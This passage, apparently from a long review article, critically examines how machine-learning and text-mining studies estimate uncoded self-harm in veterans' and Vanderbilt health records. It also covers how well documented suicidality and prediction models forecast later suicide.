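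5. It converts scores into probabilities. If a subtype's share is 8%, it provisionally relabels 8% of uncoded patients as cases, choosing them so that their scores are distributed like those of the coded cases. It then fits a curve that gives the share of relabelled patients at each score.
6. Each uncoded patient now has one probability per subtype, and the algorithm combines them:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

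The last formula gives the probability that a patient belongs to at least one subtype, assuming the subtypes are independent. A patient with a 5% probability for each of 14 subtypes gets a combined probability of 51% (1 − 0.95^14), so a slight overestimate for every subtype could produce a large overestimate of the combined probability.

Kumar and Lambert tested PULSNAR on synthetic data with five subtypes, which were equally common among the labelled cases but very unequally common among the hidden ones. Hidden cases made up between 1% and 50% of the unlabelled group. PULSNAR's estimates were close to the true share across this range, while five methods that assume the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases estimated too high or too low for at least some shares. PULSNAR also did best on six public datasets, including ones on frog calls and dry beans, in which the researchers had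 hidden some of the known labels.

The researchers hid the labels subtype by subtype, so these tests show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. In real records, however, the chance that self-harm is coded could vary within a subtype, for example between hospitals or between older and younger patients.

Kumar and Lambert describe two ways the estimate can go wrong. If a subtype has no coded cases, the algorithm has nothing to compare its hidden cases with and will usually underestimate the total. If two groups of coded cases are nearly identical, the algorithm counts the same hidden cases twice. Double counting is a particular problem when the random-sample assumption is true, because the method always forms at least two groups. They report that a few unnecessary groups raise the estimate only slightly when the assumption is false.

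The team has also used PULSNAR for opioid use disorder. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Kumar, Moomtaheen and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.3 million insured patients who had filled an opioid prescription. Of these, 1.35% had a diagnosis of the disorder, and the PULSNAR estimate of prevalence was 5.08%.

### The estimate for 1.3 million veterans

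*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, published in June 2026, applied PULSNAR to a random quarter of the 5.3 million veterans who had been enrolled in the VHA for at least two years between October 1999 and August 2019. The inputs were each veteran's age at enrolment and yes/no entries for diagnoses, procedures and clinical observations, but no notes. Of these 159,049 features, only 1,302 were useful to the classifier.

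The team removed the self-harm codes from this list because those codes defined the cases, but kept a code for suicidal ideation, which became the second most useful feature. Some of the veterans counted as uncoded therefore had that code, and an ordinary code search would have found them.

Only 24,625 of the 1,329,120 veterans had a self-harm code, and a classifier trained on such unbalanced data tends to favour the larger group. The team therefore drew 52 random sets of uncoded veterans, each about as large as the coded group, ran the algorithm on each set together with all the coded cases, and averaged the results. The calculation can run on an ordinary server, and scoring the full cohort took about 63 hours.

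| Method | Uncoded veterans who are hidden cases | Overall prevalence | Share of cases with a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes alone | not estimated | 1.85% | not estimated |
| PULSCAR (random sample) | 1.65% | 3.47% | 53% |
| PULSNAR (14 subtypes) | 8.77% | 10.46% | 18% |

From the same records, the algorithms estimate about 21,500 uncoded cases if the coded cases are a random sample of all cases, and 114,400 if they are not. The study explains the gap by saying that veterans' coded cases are not a random sample. That is very likely true, but the gap does not prove it, because double counting could also have raised PULSNAR's estimate. There are ways to test the random-sample assumption, as in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), but the veterans study does not report such a test.

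As expected, poisonings, thoughts of self-harm and borderline personality disorder are among the most useful features, but seven of the top 15 are operations or scans, including a bowel bypass and the removal of part of a collarbone. Some of these may reflect serious injuries. Others may be there by chance, because features are ranked by their average contribution each time the classifier uses them, so a rare procedure that helped once or twice can rank high. This matters because the same scores also influence how the algorithm sorts cases into subtypes.

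Coded veterans also had about 20 times the odds of many other diagnoses, including major depression, chronic pain and sleep disorders. Similar odds across such different conditions suggest that the classifier partly learned how thoroughly staff had coded a veteran's record. If so, it would tend to miss veterans with few codes of any kind.

Coded data may also miss self-harm among older veterans. Only 801 coded cases were 60 or older when they enrolled, compared with 317,529 uncoded veterans. Older veterans may have self-harmed less, or clinicians may have coded their self-harm less often, and coded data alone can't show which.

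### Correcting the probabilities against charts

To check the probabilities, the team read the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one from each one-percentage-point band between 0.01 and 0.97. The probabilities added up to about 48, the number of cases expected if they were accurate, but the charts documented self-harm for only 39.

The team corrected the excess by adding the same constant to every patient's log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and the corrected probability is:

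corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(log-odds + k))

*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* reports k = −0.54, the value that makes the 97 corrected probabilities add up to 39.

- A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. Subtracting 0.54 leaves 1.66, which converts back to a probability of 0.84.
- A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Subtracting 0.54 gives −0.54, which converts back to 0.37.

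Adding −0.54 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.58. Probabilities near 1 barely change, while low ones shrink by up to 42%. A probability of 0.05, for example, becomes 0.03. The correction lowers the estimated number of cases but doesn't change how the algorithm ranks patients.

The correction lowers the estimated number of uncoded cases among the 1,304,495 veterans without a code from about 114,400 to 80,575, or 6.18% of the group. Adding the 24,625 coded cases gives an overall prevalence of 7.91%. By this estimate, codes capture 24,625 / (24,625 + 80,575) = 23.4% of the veterans whose self-harm appears somewhere in the record (95% confidence interval 17.76% to 31.51%).

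### How much the estimate can bear

The corrected estimate rests on 97 charts, and too few of them came from veterans with low probabilities for a reliable count of cases. About half came from veterans with a probability of 0.5 or more. At most about 18% of uncoded veterans can have been in that range, because their average probability was 8.77%. Fewer than ten charts came from below 0.10, where a large share of the veterans must be, and a small error in the rate for that group changes the total by thousands of people.

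The correction also assumes that the probabilities are off by the same amount, in log-odds, across the whole range. Because this shrinks low probabilities the most proportionally, it cut the estimate for the whole population by 30%, although chart review found only about 18% fewer cases than predicted. If PULSNAR's probabilities were too high at the top of the range and about right at the bottom, the corrected total would be too low. A random sample of several hundred uncoded veterans would test this better, though most of their charts would show no self-harm.

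The team resampled the 97 charts 100,000 times and recalculated the constant each time, which gave a confidence interval from −1.14 to −0.03. At the upper end there is almost no correction, so the charts only narrowly rule out the original estimate of 8.77%. The interval accounts for chance in which charts were drawn, but not for uncertainty about the number of subtypes or about the assumption that each subtype's coded cases are typical.

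The veterans study calls its PULSNAR estimate an upper bound, which would mean the true figure is no higher. Kumar and Lambert had earlier written that they could guarantee an upper bound for PULSCAR but not for PULSNAR, which divides cases into subtypes. Their caution seems right, because a subtype with no coded cases would push the estimate down.

The method also assumes that every self-harm code is correct. At Vanderbilt, 15% of the ICD-10-CM codes for suicide attempt were wrong, and an older study there found a much higher error rate for ICD-9 codes. Veterans with a wrong code look like ordinary uncoded veterans, so treating them as known cases could make the algorithm find too many hidden ones. Chart review would correct some of this excess, but the 23.4% also counts every coded veteran as a true case. If 15% of the codes were wrong and the number of hidden cases stayed the same, the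 figure would be about 21%.

To support its estimate, the study cites earlier research in which about 6% to 16% of veterans had ever injured themselves without suicidal intent. This is weak support because that range includes both 7.91% and the uncorrected 10.46%, and because the earlier research measured something different. The VHA estimate includes suicide attempts and leaves out self-harm that no clinician recorded.

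The data also end in August 2019, and about 16 of the 20 years predate US hospitals' switch from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015. Coding under the older system often lost the intent behind an injury, and it may have improved since the data were collected. The figure may also not apply to other health systems, which have different patients and reasons to code.

Still, the conclusion that codes miss most documented self-harm would hold despite fairly large errors. Codes would capture half of it only if about 1.9% of uncoded veterans had a documented history, which is less than half the lower confidence limit of 4.1%. The rough calculation from Vanderbilt's notes, which used no positive-unlabeled learning, also suggests that codes miss most of it.

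The estimate is much less informative about individual veterans, because notes and codes contain different information. A veteran whose only suicide attempt came before enrolment may have nothing unusual in the coded data, in which case PULSNAR can't identify that person. Other veterans have the injuries, substance use and severe mental illness typical of coded cases, but no mention of self-harm in their notes. Some of them may have self-harmed without telling anyone, and others may only resemble people who have. Chart review can't separate these two groups, so it counts both as false flags.

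## What clinical review of the highest-scoring flags found

Reviewers at Vanderbilt read the charts of the 200 patients whose notes ranked highest for suicidal ideation and the 200 whose notes ranked highest for suicide attempts, and confirmed nearly all of the flags. In the veterans study, reviewers read 97 charts of patients without a self-harm code and found documented self-harm in only half of those the algorithm had scored as likely cases. Much of the difference in confirmation rates comes from which charts each team chose to read.

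### Precision at K

Precision at K measures how good the top of a ranked list is:

precision at K = (true cases among the K highest-ranked patients) / K

If reviewers confirm 45 of the top 50 patients, precision at 50 is 90%. The measure suits a ranked list because a reader starts at the top and stops when time runs out. It also takes little work to calculate, since reviewers only have to read K charts.

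But precision at K depends on how many cases there are to find. In a clinic with 60 true cases, even a perfect ranking has a precision at 200 of 30%. In a repository with tens of thousands of cases, the 200 highest-ranked records can all be the most obvious cases.

Vanderbilt's repository is the second kind. Bejan and colleagues eventually assembled 22,218 patients with ideation, at an estimated precision of at least 90%, which implies about 20,000 true cases. The confirmed patients in the top 200 are about 1% of these, so we can infer very little about the other 99% from the precision of the top 200.

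### The top 200 at Vanderbilt

Two reviewers searched each patient's entire record for evidence of suicidal intent, and a clinician settled their disagreements. A diagnosis code was not enough without support in the notes.

Bejan and colleagues do not report hiding the codes or the ranking from the reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a chart came from the top of the list may search harder for evidence, or be more willing to count an ambiguous sentence as evidence. This probably made little difference for charts that mention suicide repeatedly, but any effect would have raised the measured precision.

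The reviewers confirmed 197 of the 200 patients for ideation (98.5%) and 193 of the 200 for attempts (96.5%). The medical center's own news summary, from VUMC, gives the same counts.

The study also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 98.6% for ideation and 97.3% for attempts within these 200 charts. The abstract mislabels both figures as AUROC. These areas add almost nothing, because when 98.5% of the charts are true cases, ranking them at random would give an area of about 98.5%.

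Denials caused hardly any errors at the top of the lists. Half of the patients on the full ideation list had only negated mentions, but none of the top 200 did. The top 200 on the attempt list included one such patient, and the reviewers rejected that flag. A patient with enough mentions to rank this high will usually have at least one that the software classifies as affirmed, so the negation filter removes few patients at this level.

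### Uncoded patients in the top 200

Most of the confirmed patients already had a diagnosis code for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The confirmed counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages, and the confidence intervals from those counts.

| | Ideation | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a code | 170 | 149 |
| Confirmed | 170 (100%) | 147 (98.7%) |
| Patients without a code | 30 | 51 |
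| Confirmed | 27 (90%) | 46 (90.2%) |
| 95% confidence interval for uncoded patients | 74% to 97% | 79% to 96% |

The strongest flags therefore mostly pointed to patients whom a search by code would have found. Coded patients made up 12.9% of the full ideation list but 85% of its top 200. For attempts, the share rose from 23.5% to 74.5%. A reviewer reading these top-ranked charts would find a new case in about one of every seven for ideation and one of every four for attempts.

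A hospital looking for uncoded patients can avoid most of this wasted reading by removing everyone with a code before ranking. It should then expect a precision closer to 90% than to 98.5%, because all three wrong flags for ideation and five of the seven for attempts were for uncoded patients.

Even 90% may be too optimistic for most uncoded patients. Reviewers checked well under 1% of the 162,994 uncoded patients on the ideation list and of the 40,345 on the attempt list, all from the very top. The 30 checked for ideation had notes that ranked above those of more than 186,000 other people. They may have had long psychiatric histories, and their notes probably discussed suicide at length. A more typical uncoded patient might have a single sentence about an old attempt in an admission note.

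Precision was much lower in the Boston pregnancy study, where Zhong and colleagues confirmed 30% of a sample of flagged women without a code. They sampled from everyone who passed the context rules, however weak the evidence, and counted only behaviour around the time of the pregnancy.

### Further down the Vanderbilt list

Bejan and colleagues also wanted to know how far down each list they could go before precision fell below 90% or 80%. Reading thousands of charts was not practical, so they estimated it:

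1. Patients whose charts reviewers had read, or who had a psychiatric form with yes/no answers about suicide, kept the label from that source.
2. Every other patient got a probability based on rank, starting at 1 for the first patient on the list and falling to 0 for the last.
3. In the version that the team preferred, a patient with a relevant code got either this probability or the known precision of the codes, whichever was higher.
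4. The software used a random number to label each remaining patient as a case or a non-case, in line with the probability, and calculated precision at every K from the labels.

The results, for patients with at least one affirmed mention, were:

| | Patients in the list | Never read by a reviewer | Without a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation, 90% precision | 1,321 | 952 (72%) | 189 |
| Ideation, 80% precision | 5,790 | 5,290 (91%) | 1,519 |
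| Attempt, 90% precision | 390 | 138 (35%) | 84 |
| Attempt, 80% precision | 1,455 | 1,034 (71%) | 313 |

The precision in the first column is largely an assumption. Patients lower on the list are plausibly less likely to be cases, and the share with a code does fall with rank. But that does not show how quickly precision falls, and a different rate of decline would give different list lengths. For an uncoded patient with no form and an unread chart, the probability depended on rank alone. The team acknowledges that its review gives less insight into patients with lower scores.

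Even if the assumption is right, the method finds few uncoded patients. The longest ideation list contains 1,519 of them, less than 1% of the uncoded patients the search retrieved. The text ranking supplied 1,209 of the 22,218 patients in the ideation group. Chart reviews and psychiatric forms raised that number to 6,670, and the other 15,548 patients (70%) came from ICD-10-CM codes.

The psychiatric forms offer a rough check that doesn't depend on the rank formula. On the ideation list, 4,484 of the 8,792 patients with a form (51%) had answered yes to at least one relevant question. On the attempt list, 2,164 of the 3,544 patients with a form (61%) had done so. Staff probably give these forms mostly to patients with psychiatric problems, so true cases are likely to be less common among the other patients on the lists. A hospital that treated every patient on the ideation list as a case would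 probably be wrong about half the time or more.

### Ninety-seven uncoded veterans

*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* chose its charts differently, taking one uncoded veteran's chart from each one-percentage-point step of PULSNAR's probabilities.

Four health informaticists reviewed the charts. A single veteran's notes often ran to more than 500,000 lines, so the reviewers searched them using keywords agreed in advance with a psychiatrist. They then discussed the evidence in every case with the psychiatrist, even when they all agreed. Each chart took a reviewer between 25 minutes and two hours, or roughly 40 to 200 hours for all 97.

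They found documented self-harm in 39 charts. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm's precision was 50% and its recall was 62%, which correspond to these counts:

| | Self-harm documented | None documented |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.5 or more (48 charts) | 24 | 24 |
| Probability below 0.5 (49 charts) | 15 | 34 |

Half of the flagged charts documented self-harm, as did 31% of the unflagged charts. Because so few charts were reviewed, the precision could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%, and the true difference between flagged and unflagged charts could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 40 percentage points. The AUROC was only 0.68.

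The algorithm's output matched the reviewers' final decision on 58 of the 97 charts, the same number that a rule flagging nobody would have matched.

The precision and recall measured in this sample would not apply directly to a hospital that flagged every veteran scoring above 0.5, because low probabilities are much more common among all uncoded veterans than in the sample. If 5% of uncoded veterans scored above 0.5 and half of those were true cases, the flags would correctly identify 2.5% of all uncoded veterans. The team estimates that 6.18% of uncoded veterans have documented self-harm, so recall would be about 40% instead of 62%.

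### The highest-scoring veterans

The study also sorts the charts into three levels of probability and compares these with how far the reviewers agreed. It reports only percentages, so the counts below are calculated from them. They add up to the correct total of 97.

| Probability | Charts | All four reviewers found self-harm | Reviewers disagreed | No reviewer found self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
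| Below 25% | 24 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| 25% to 75% | 50 | 15 | 11 | 24 |
| Above 75% | 23 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

The share of charts in which at least one reviewer found self-harm rose with the predicted probability, from 29% at the lowest level to 52% in the middle and 70% at the top. But all four reviewers found self-harm in only 4 of the 23 highest-scoring charts (17%), compared with 15 of the 50 in the middle (30%). The trained reviewers disagreed on more than half of the highest-scoring charts.

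The study does not report how many of those 12 disputed charts the team finally counted as cases, and its appendix contains only code lists and agreement statistics. If the final decision never overturned a unanimous one, 17 of the 27 disputed charts became cases (39 total cases minus 22 unanimous ones). Only 15 disputed charts were outside the top level, so at least two of the 17 were in it. Between 6 and 16 of the 23 highest-scoring charts were therefore true cases, a precision of 26% to 70%. If the disputed charts at the top became cases at the same rate as the others, the precision would be about 50%.

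PULSNAR's probabilities for these 23 charts add up to about 20 cases, or about 18 after the team's statistical correction. Both totals are above the maximum of 16. At the lowest level, the original probabilities add up to about 3 cases and the corrected ones to about 2, while the reviewers found between 3 and 7.

If this pattern holds, the corrected estimate of 6.18% is probably too low. But with only 24 charts at the lowest level, the mismatch could easily be due to chance.

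### How often the reviewers missed or disputed the evidence

Researchers judge these systems against chart review, but reviewers also make mistakes. In the veterans study, at least one of the four reviewers missed the evidence in 11 of the 39 charts (28%) that the team finally counted as cases. Of the 156 separate readings of those charts, 17 (11%) were misses. The reviewers had search tools and spent more time on each chart than a typical appointment lasts, so a busy clinician would probably miss more.

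Agreement between pairs of reviewers ranged from 76% to 95%. For all four reviewers together, Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.67. Each reviewer differed from the final decision on between 11 and 17 of the 97 charts.

Some disagreements were about what counts as self-harm, mainly whether to include veterans who had punched a wall or door without saying that they wanted to hurt themselves. One reviewer initially counted many of these episodes as non-suicidal self-injury and arrived at 45 cases. The others mostly did not, because they looked for intent to self-harm or at least a foreseeable injury. When veterans described their drinking as a slow way of destroying themselves, the reviewers generally classified it as a substance use disorder unless there was an acute episode with explicit intent.

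The final count of 39 uses a broad definition of self-harm that includes punching objects. A narrower definition would have produced fewer cases and a lower estimate of uncoded self-harm, so codes would have seemed to capture more than 23.4% of the total. The study does not report how many of the 39 charts counted only because of the broad definition.

Reviewers can agree much more often when the question is narrower. In Edgcomb and colleagues' study of children's emergency visits at UCLA, the two annotators gave the same answer for 3,695 of 3,828 visits (96.5%). They used a modified version of a standard tool, the Columbia Classification Algorithm for Suicide Assessment, and judged one visit at a time, with seven or eight notes on average, rather than a veteran's whole history. The notes for 33 visits still did not contain enough information for a decision.

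### Why the two studies differ

The reviewers read the same notes that the Vanderbilt system had searched, so a flag was wrong only if the words did not mean what they appeared to mean. PULSNAR did not use the notes. It inferred self-harm from coded data, which may not record an old attempt.

The choice of charts made the difference larger. Vanderbilt's reviewers read charts from the very top of the ranking, where most patients had a diagnosis code. The veterans study excluded coded patients and took half of its charts from people to whom the algorithm gave less than a 50% probability of having self-harmed. The fairest comparison is between uncoded patients near the top of each ranking. In that group, Vanderbilt's reviewers confirmed 90% of the flags for ideation and 90% of those for attempts, while reviewers in the veterans study confirmed somewhere between 26% and 70%.

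That comparison is still imperfect. The 23 veterans were sampled evenly across predicted probabilities from 0.75 to 0.97, so only a few had scores near the very top. Nobody has read the charts of the 200 highest-scoring uncoded veterans, and precision among them could be higher. The studies also differed in what they counted, as the Vanderbilt reviewers required evidence of suicidal thoughts or intent, while the veterans' reviewers included self-harm without it.

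The veterans study calls high probabilities for people with no documented self-harm "a desirable feature", because the notes might also leave it out. That is possible, but by this reasoning no chart could count against the algorithm, since any flag the chart didn't confirm might be a hidden case.

A better test would be to follow the unconfirmed patients and see whether more of them later have documented self-harm than similar patients with low scores. The study suggests a comparable check of predictions against future diagnosis codes, but for conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder, which VHA clinicians usually code if they document it.

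### Other reviews of uncoded patients

Few other studies have checked strong flags in uncoded patients separately. One exception is the test of the neural network trained on veterans' notes, in which seven of 16 flagged notes were true cases. *Leveraging Contextual Relatedness to Identify Suicide Documentation in Clinical Notes* (Workman, Goulet and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the zero-shot study, reports a precision of 94%. That figure counts as correct eight notes that mentioned only risk factors, which could be as common as a family history of mental illness or a firearm at home.

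Many veterans have at least one of these risk factors. The team did not count them in low-scoring notes, so we can't tell whether the network found more of them than chance would. The abstract of *Identifying suicide documentation in clinical notes through zero-shot learning* wrongly describes the 94% as accuracy in finding notes that document suicidality, when the correct figure is 44%.

The two psychologists in that study also read the notes together and settled differences as they went. This probably reduced missed evidence, but it left no measure of how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

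The experts who checked 5,040 texts for the Spanish BIFAP project agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. But Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues do not report results separately for patients without a code, and they leave a comparison with code-based searches to future work. Reviewing a few hundred charts from uncoded patients, sampled at several points in a ranking, would measure precision for that group better than reviewing thousands of charts from coded and uncoded patients together.

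### What a confirmed flag means

In both studies, "confirmed" means that a clinician documented suicidal thoughts, an attempt or self-harm at some time, not that the patient is at risk today. A flag can therefore be correct for a patient who has already died. Of the 22,218 patients in Vanderbilt's ideation group, 541 had died, of any cause.

The reviewers of the veterans' charts also looked for self-harm at any time, whereas VHA policy focuses on suicidal behaviour in the past 12 months. A chart that confirms an attempt from before enrolment would count as a correct flag, but the VHA's routine monitoring would not treat the attempt as current.

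Bejan and colleagues write that clinical use would need a system that detects new events. A later study, *Scalable incident detection via natural language processing and probabilistic language models* (2024), adapted the same approach to look for new suicide attempts in 89,428 records, with an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.77.

That figure is not comparable with the 97.3%, which covered only the 200 highest-ranked patients and counted attempts at any time. The later study also used two reference standards, chart review and diagnosis codes. When codes are the standard, an uncoded attempt that the system correctly finds counts as a false positive.

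## How far a documented history predicts later suicide

A correct flag documents suicidal thoughts or attempts, which are risk factors, meaning that people who have had them die by suicide more often than people who haven't. But nearly everyone with such a history will not die by suicide, so the history alone doesn't predict which people will.

### A strong risk factor for a rare event

*Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans* (Mitra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that about one in 100 people who survive a suicide attempt die by suicide within the next year, roughly 100 times the rate in the general population. Few risk factors in medicine are that strong, but a system that flagged exactly these people would still have a precision of only about 1% in predicting suicide within the year.

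Most documented histories are weaker evidence than a recent attempt. The Utah study by Coon and colleagues, which looked for suicidality in the codes and notes of 4,000 people who had died by suicide, allows a rough estimate of how well each kind of history predicts suicide. The likelihood ratio is the share of those people with a given documented history divided by the share of controls with it. For a rare event, precision is approximately this ratio multiplied by the base rate. The last column uses the 2021 US rate of about 14.5 suicides per 100,000 people (48,183 deaths).

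| Earlier suicidality | People who died by suicide | Controls | Likelihood ratio | Approximate suicides per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In codes | 41.7% | 6.4% | 6.5 | 94 |
| In notes only | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.3 | 33 |
| None found | 43.7% | 87.1% | 0.5 | 7 |

These rates are approximate, because the controls had the same sex and birth year as the people who died and Utah's patients differ from the US population. The first two rows can still be compared. A history that appears only in the notes roughly doubled the risk, while a coded history multiplied it by more than six. Uncoded histories probably include more old or passing episodes, and the software that found them made some mistakes.

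In these data, when uncoded patients are added to a list of people at risk, the list includes more of the later suicides, but the average yearly suicide risk of the people on it falls from about 94 to 63 per 100,000.

### What the systematic reviews found

Prediction models combine a patient's history with information such as age, diagnoses, medication and recent visits. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review in JAMA Psychiatry, covered 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or more, but for deaths by suicide most had a precision of 1% or less. Precision stayed very low when the review simulated using the models in populations with different characteristics.

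*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. In cohort studies of suicide, the models had a recall of 45% and a specificity of 95%. Precision was 6% for suicide, 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment and 9% for either outcome. Older paper-based risk scales did about as well, with a precision of 5.5% for suicide in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues).

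The 6% figure is probably too high. It is based on an assumed suicide rate of 0.7%, the pooled rate from the 12 suicide cohorts. In eight of these, the rate was 0.2% or lower, and seven of those eight had a precision between 0.3% and 1.6%. A few unusual studies raised the pooled rate. Two Danish studies combined people who had died by suicide with a sample of the population, so their rates of about 5% were a result of the study design. An Iranian study followed people who had attempted suicide, and 8.4% of them died by suicide. Without these studies, the 2025 review's estimate would probably be similar to the 2019 review's.

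Spittal and colleagues also calculated precision for a hypothetical model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% |
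| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

Models may be unable to reach the figures in the rows for people with a history of self-harm. Much of a model's power comes from separating people with a history from people without one, which doesn't help when everyone in the group has one. In the Iranian study, the likelihood ratio was only 1.8, so a flag raised the probability of suicide from 8.4% to 14%.

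Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 167 models. They judged models mainly by calibration and the C index, which for a yes/no outcome is the same as the AUROC. In tests on new data, the median C index was 0.81, similar to that of models doctors use for heart and lung disease. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new data, and all the development studies were at high risk of bias.

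Five models did well on both measures. One of them, OxMIS, estimates one-year suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues have since rebuilt it with separate models for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and bipolar disorder (*Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, 2026).

The two 2025 reviews disagree more about what to measure than about the data. A C index of 0.81 is good, but a model with that score can still have a precision below 1%. The comparison with heart disease ignores the difference in base rates, as a heart attack within ten years is far more common than a suicide within one year.

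### What notes add to coded data

Models that read notes could improve on these results if the notes contain warning signs that the coded data lack. *Predicting the Risk of Suicide by Analyzing the Text of Clinical Notes* (Poulin, Shiner and colleagues, 2014) was an early attempt, with three groups of only 70 veterans each.

A much larger study, *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Improve Electronic Health Record Suicide Risk Prediction* (2023), included all 4,584 VHA patients who died by suicide in 2017 and 2018. It matched each with five living patients in the same percentile of the VHA's existing risk score, REACH VET, which uses coded and other structured data. The best model built from the notes had an AUROC of 0.69.

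That figure is lower than the 0.80 or more of other models, but the matching makes the test harder. Cases and controls had the same REACH VET percentile, so the existing score could not separate them (AUROC 0.50). The study describes the gap between 0.50 and 0.69 as 19% additional accuracy. It also reports a six-fold further concentration of risk among patients in the top 0.1%. The notes held information that the score did not use, but in almost a third of comparisons, a model with an AUROC of 0.69 still ranks a living control above a patient who died.

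In *Using natural language processing to develop risk-tier specific suicide prediction models*, the same research group then built separate models for patients with high, moderate and low REACH VET scores. The AUROC was 0.62 for the high tier and 0.67 for the other two. In *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (2026), Dimambro, Levy and colleagues combined word counts with dictionaries of emotional and social terms, using notes from 30 to 5 days before death.

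| REACH VET tier | Deaths in 2017–2018 | People with notes in that window | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (top 1%) | 451 | 389 (86%) | 0.62 |
| Moderate (next 23%) | 2,091 | 1,436 (69%) | 0.66 |
| Low (remaining 76%) | 2,042 | 1,017 (50%) | 0.69 |

The notes helped most in the low tier, where the existing score is based on the least information. But half of the low-tier patients who died had no notes from those weeks, so a model that uses only recent notes can't detect their risk.

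In Dimambro and colleagues' study, the high-tier models flagged nobody at the cutoff used, and the combined model for the low tier flagged only people who did not die. A lower cutoff would have found more deaths but also wrongly flagged many more people, so these results reflect the cutoff as well as how well the models ranked people by risk.

Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, tested whether language models do better than word counts on the same veterans. Three models, used without further training, turned each note into a list of 768 numbers, and a second program learned to predict suicide from those numbers. They compared the methods in each tier using notes from the last 30, 90 and 270 days, leaving out the final days before death.

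With text alone, the best AUROC was 0.644. The language models did better than word counts in seven of the nine comparisons, but usually by no more than the margin of error. In the high tier with 270 days of notes, no method did much better than chance. These results are weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than the three in the study and can follow instructions about what to look for.

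Adding 61 items of structured data raised the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.75, and word counts matched the language models at the top of that range. Some of the gain may come from sex and race, which the matching did not balance. Women made up 3.6% of the people who died and 6.9% of the controls, and Black patients made up 5.2% and 10.6% respectively.

Notes also slightly improved prediction in studies without this kind of matching. Bayramli, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models*, predicted first suicide attempts at Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.868 with notes, 0.887 with structured data and 0.902 with both. At a specificity of 95%, adding the notes raised recall from 51% to 55% and precision from 9.2% to 9.7%. The model with notes found about 50 more of the 1,384 people in the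 test data who attempted suicide, with the same number of false positives. Adding notes did not improve a simpler model, naive Bayes.

Mitra and colleagues used software to find 12 social and behavioural factors in veterans' notes, including isolation and housing problems. Adding these and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation raised the AUROC for suicide within 180 days of a hospital discharge from 0.836 to 0.843. Earlier attempts and ideation, taken from structured data, were among the most influential predictors at every time horizon. In one model of suicide within seven days, adding attempts and ideation improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 23%, and the social factors improved it by a further 3%.

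Modeling the coded data in more complex ways brings similarly small gains. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, the best combination of models had a precision of 11.1% for suicide attempts among the top 1% of mental health visits, compared with 10.4% for a simple model with fewer predictors.

### Study designs that raise or lower the figures

The way researchers choose their sample can change a model's apparent precision by a factor of 50 or more. Mitra and colleagues matched each discharge that preceded a suicide with five that did not, and their best model had a precision of 81% in this sample. They calculated that its precision would be 1.07% at the real rate, with about one discharge in 2,000 preceding a suicide.

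A Pittsburgh model of first suicide attempts, which combines notes with other data, would also be less precise where attempts are rarer. Spittal and colleagues list it with a recall of 95%, a specificity of 70% and a precision of 23% in a sample where 8.8% of patients were cases. If 0.7% of patients attempted suicide within 90 days, as in one large group of mental health outpatients in the same review, its precision would be about 2% at the same recall and specificity.

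Comparing cases with selected controls can also inflate the AUROC, because controls who are much healthier than the patients a clinic sees are easier to tell apart from cases. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies.

Some studies described as prediction are really detection. *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations* counted 41 studies (51%) that predicted whether a patient had ever attempted suicide, and only 16 that followed patients forward. Other models use information recorded up to the moment of the event. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that nobody can use such a model in a clinic, because its inputs depend on the date of an attempt that has not yet happened.

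Repeated codes cause a less obvious error that affects documented histories most. The study of repeat emergency visits found that a new self-harm code often refers to the original episode. Suppose 1,000 patients have a recent self-harm code, 100 of them self-harm again within 90 days, and another 200 have only follow-up appointments that carry the old code. In the data, all 300 have a new self-harm code. A model that flagged all 1,000 patients would appear to have a precision of 30% when its true precision is 10%, so the history would look three times as predictive as it is.

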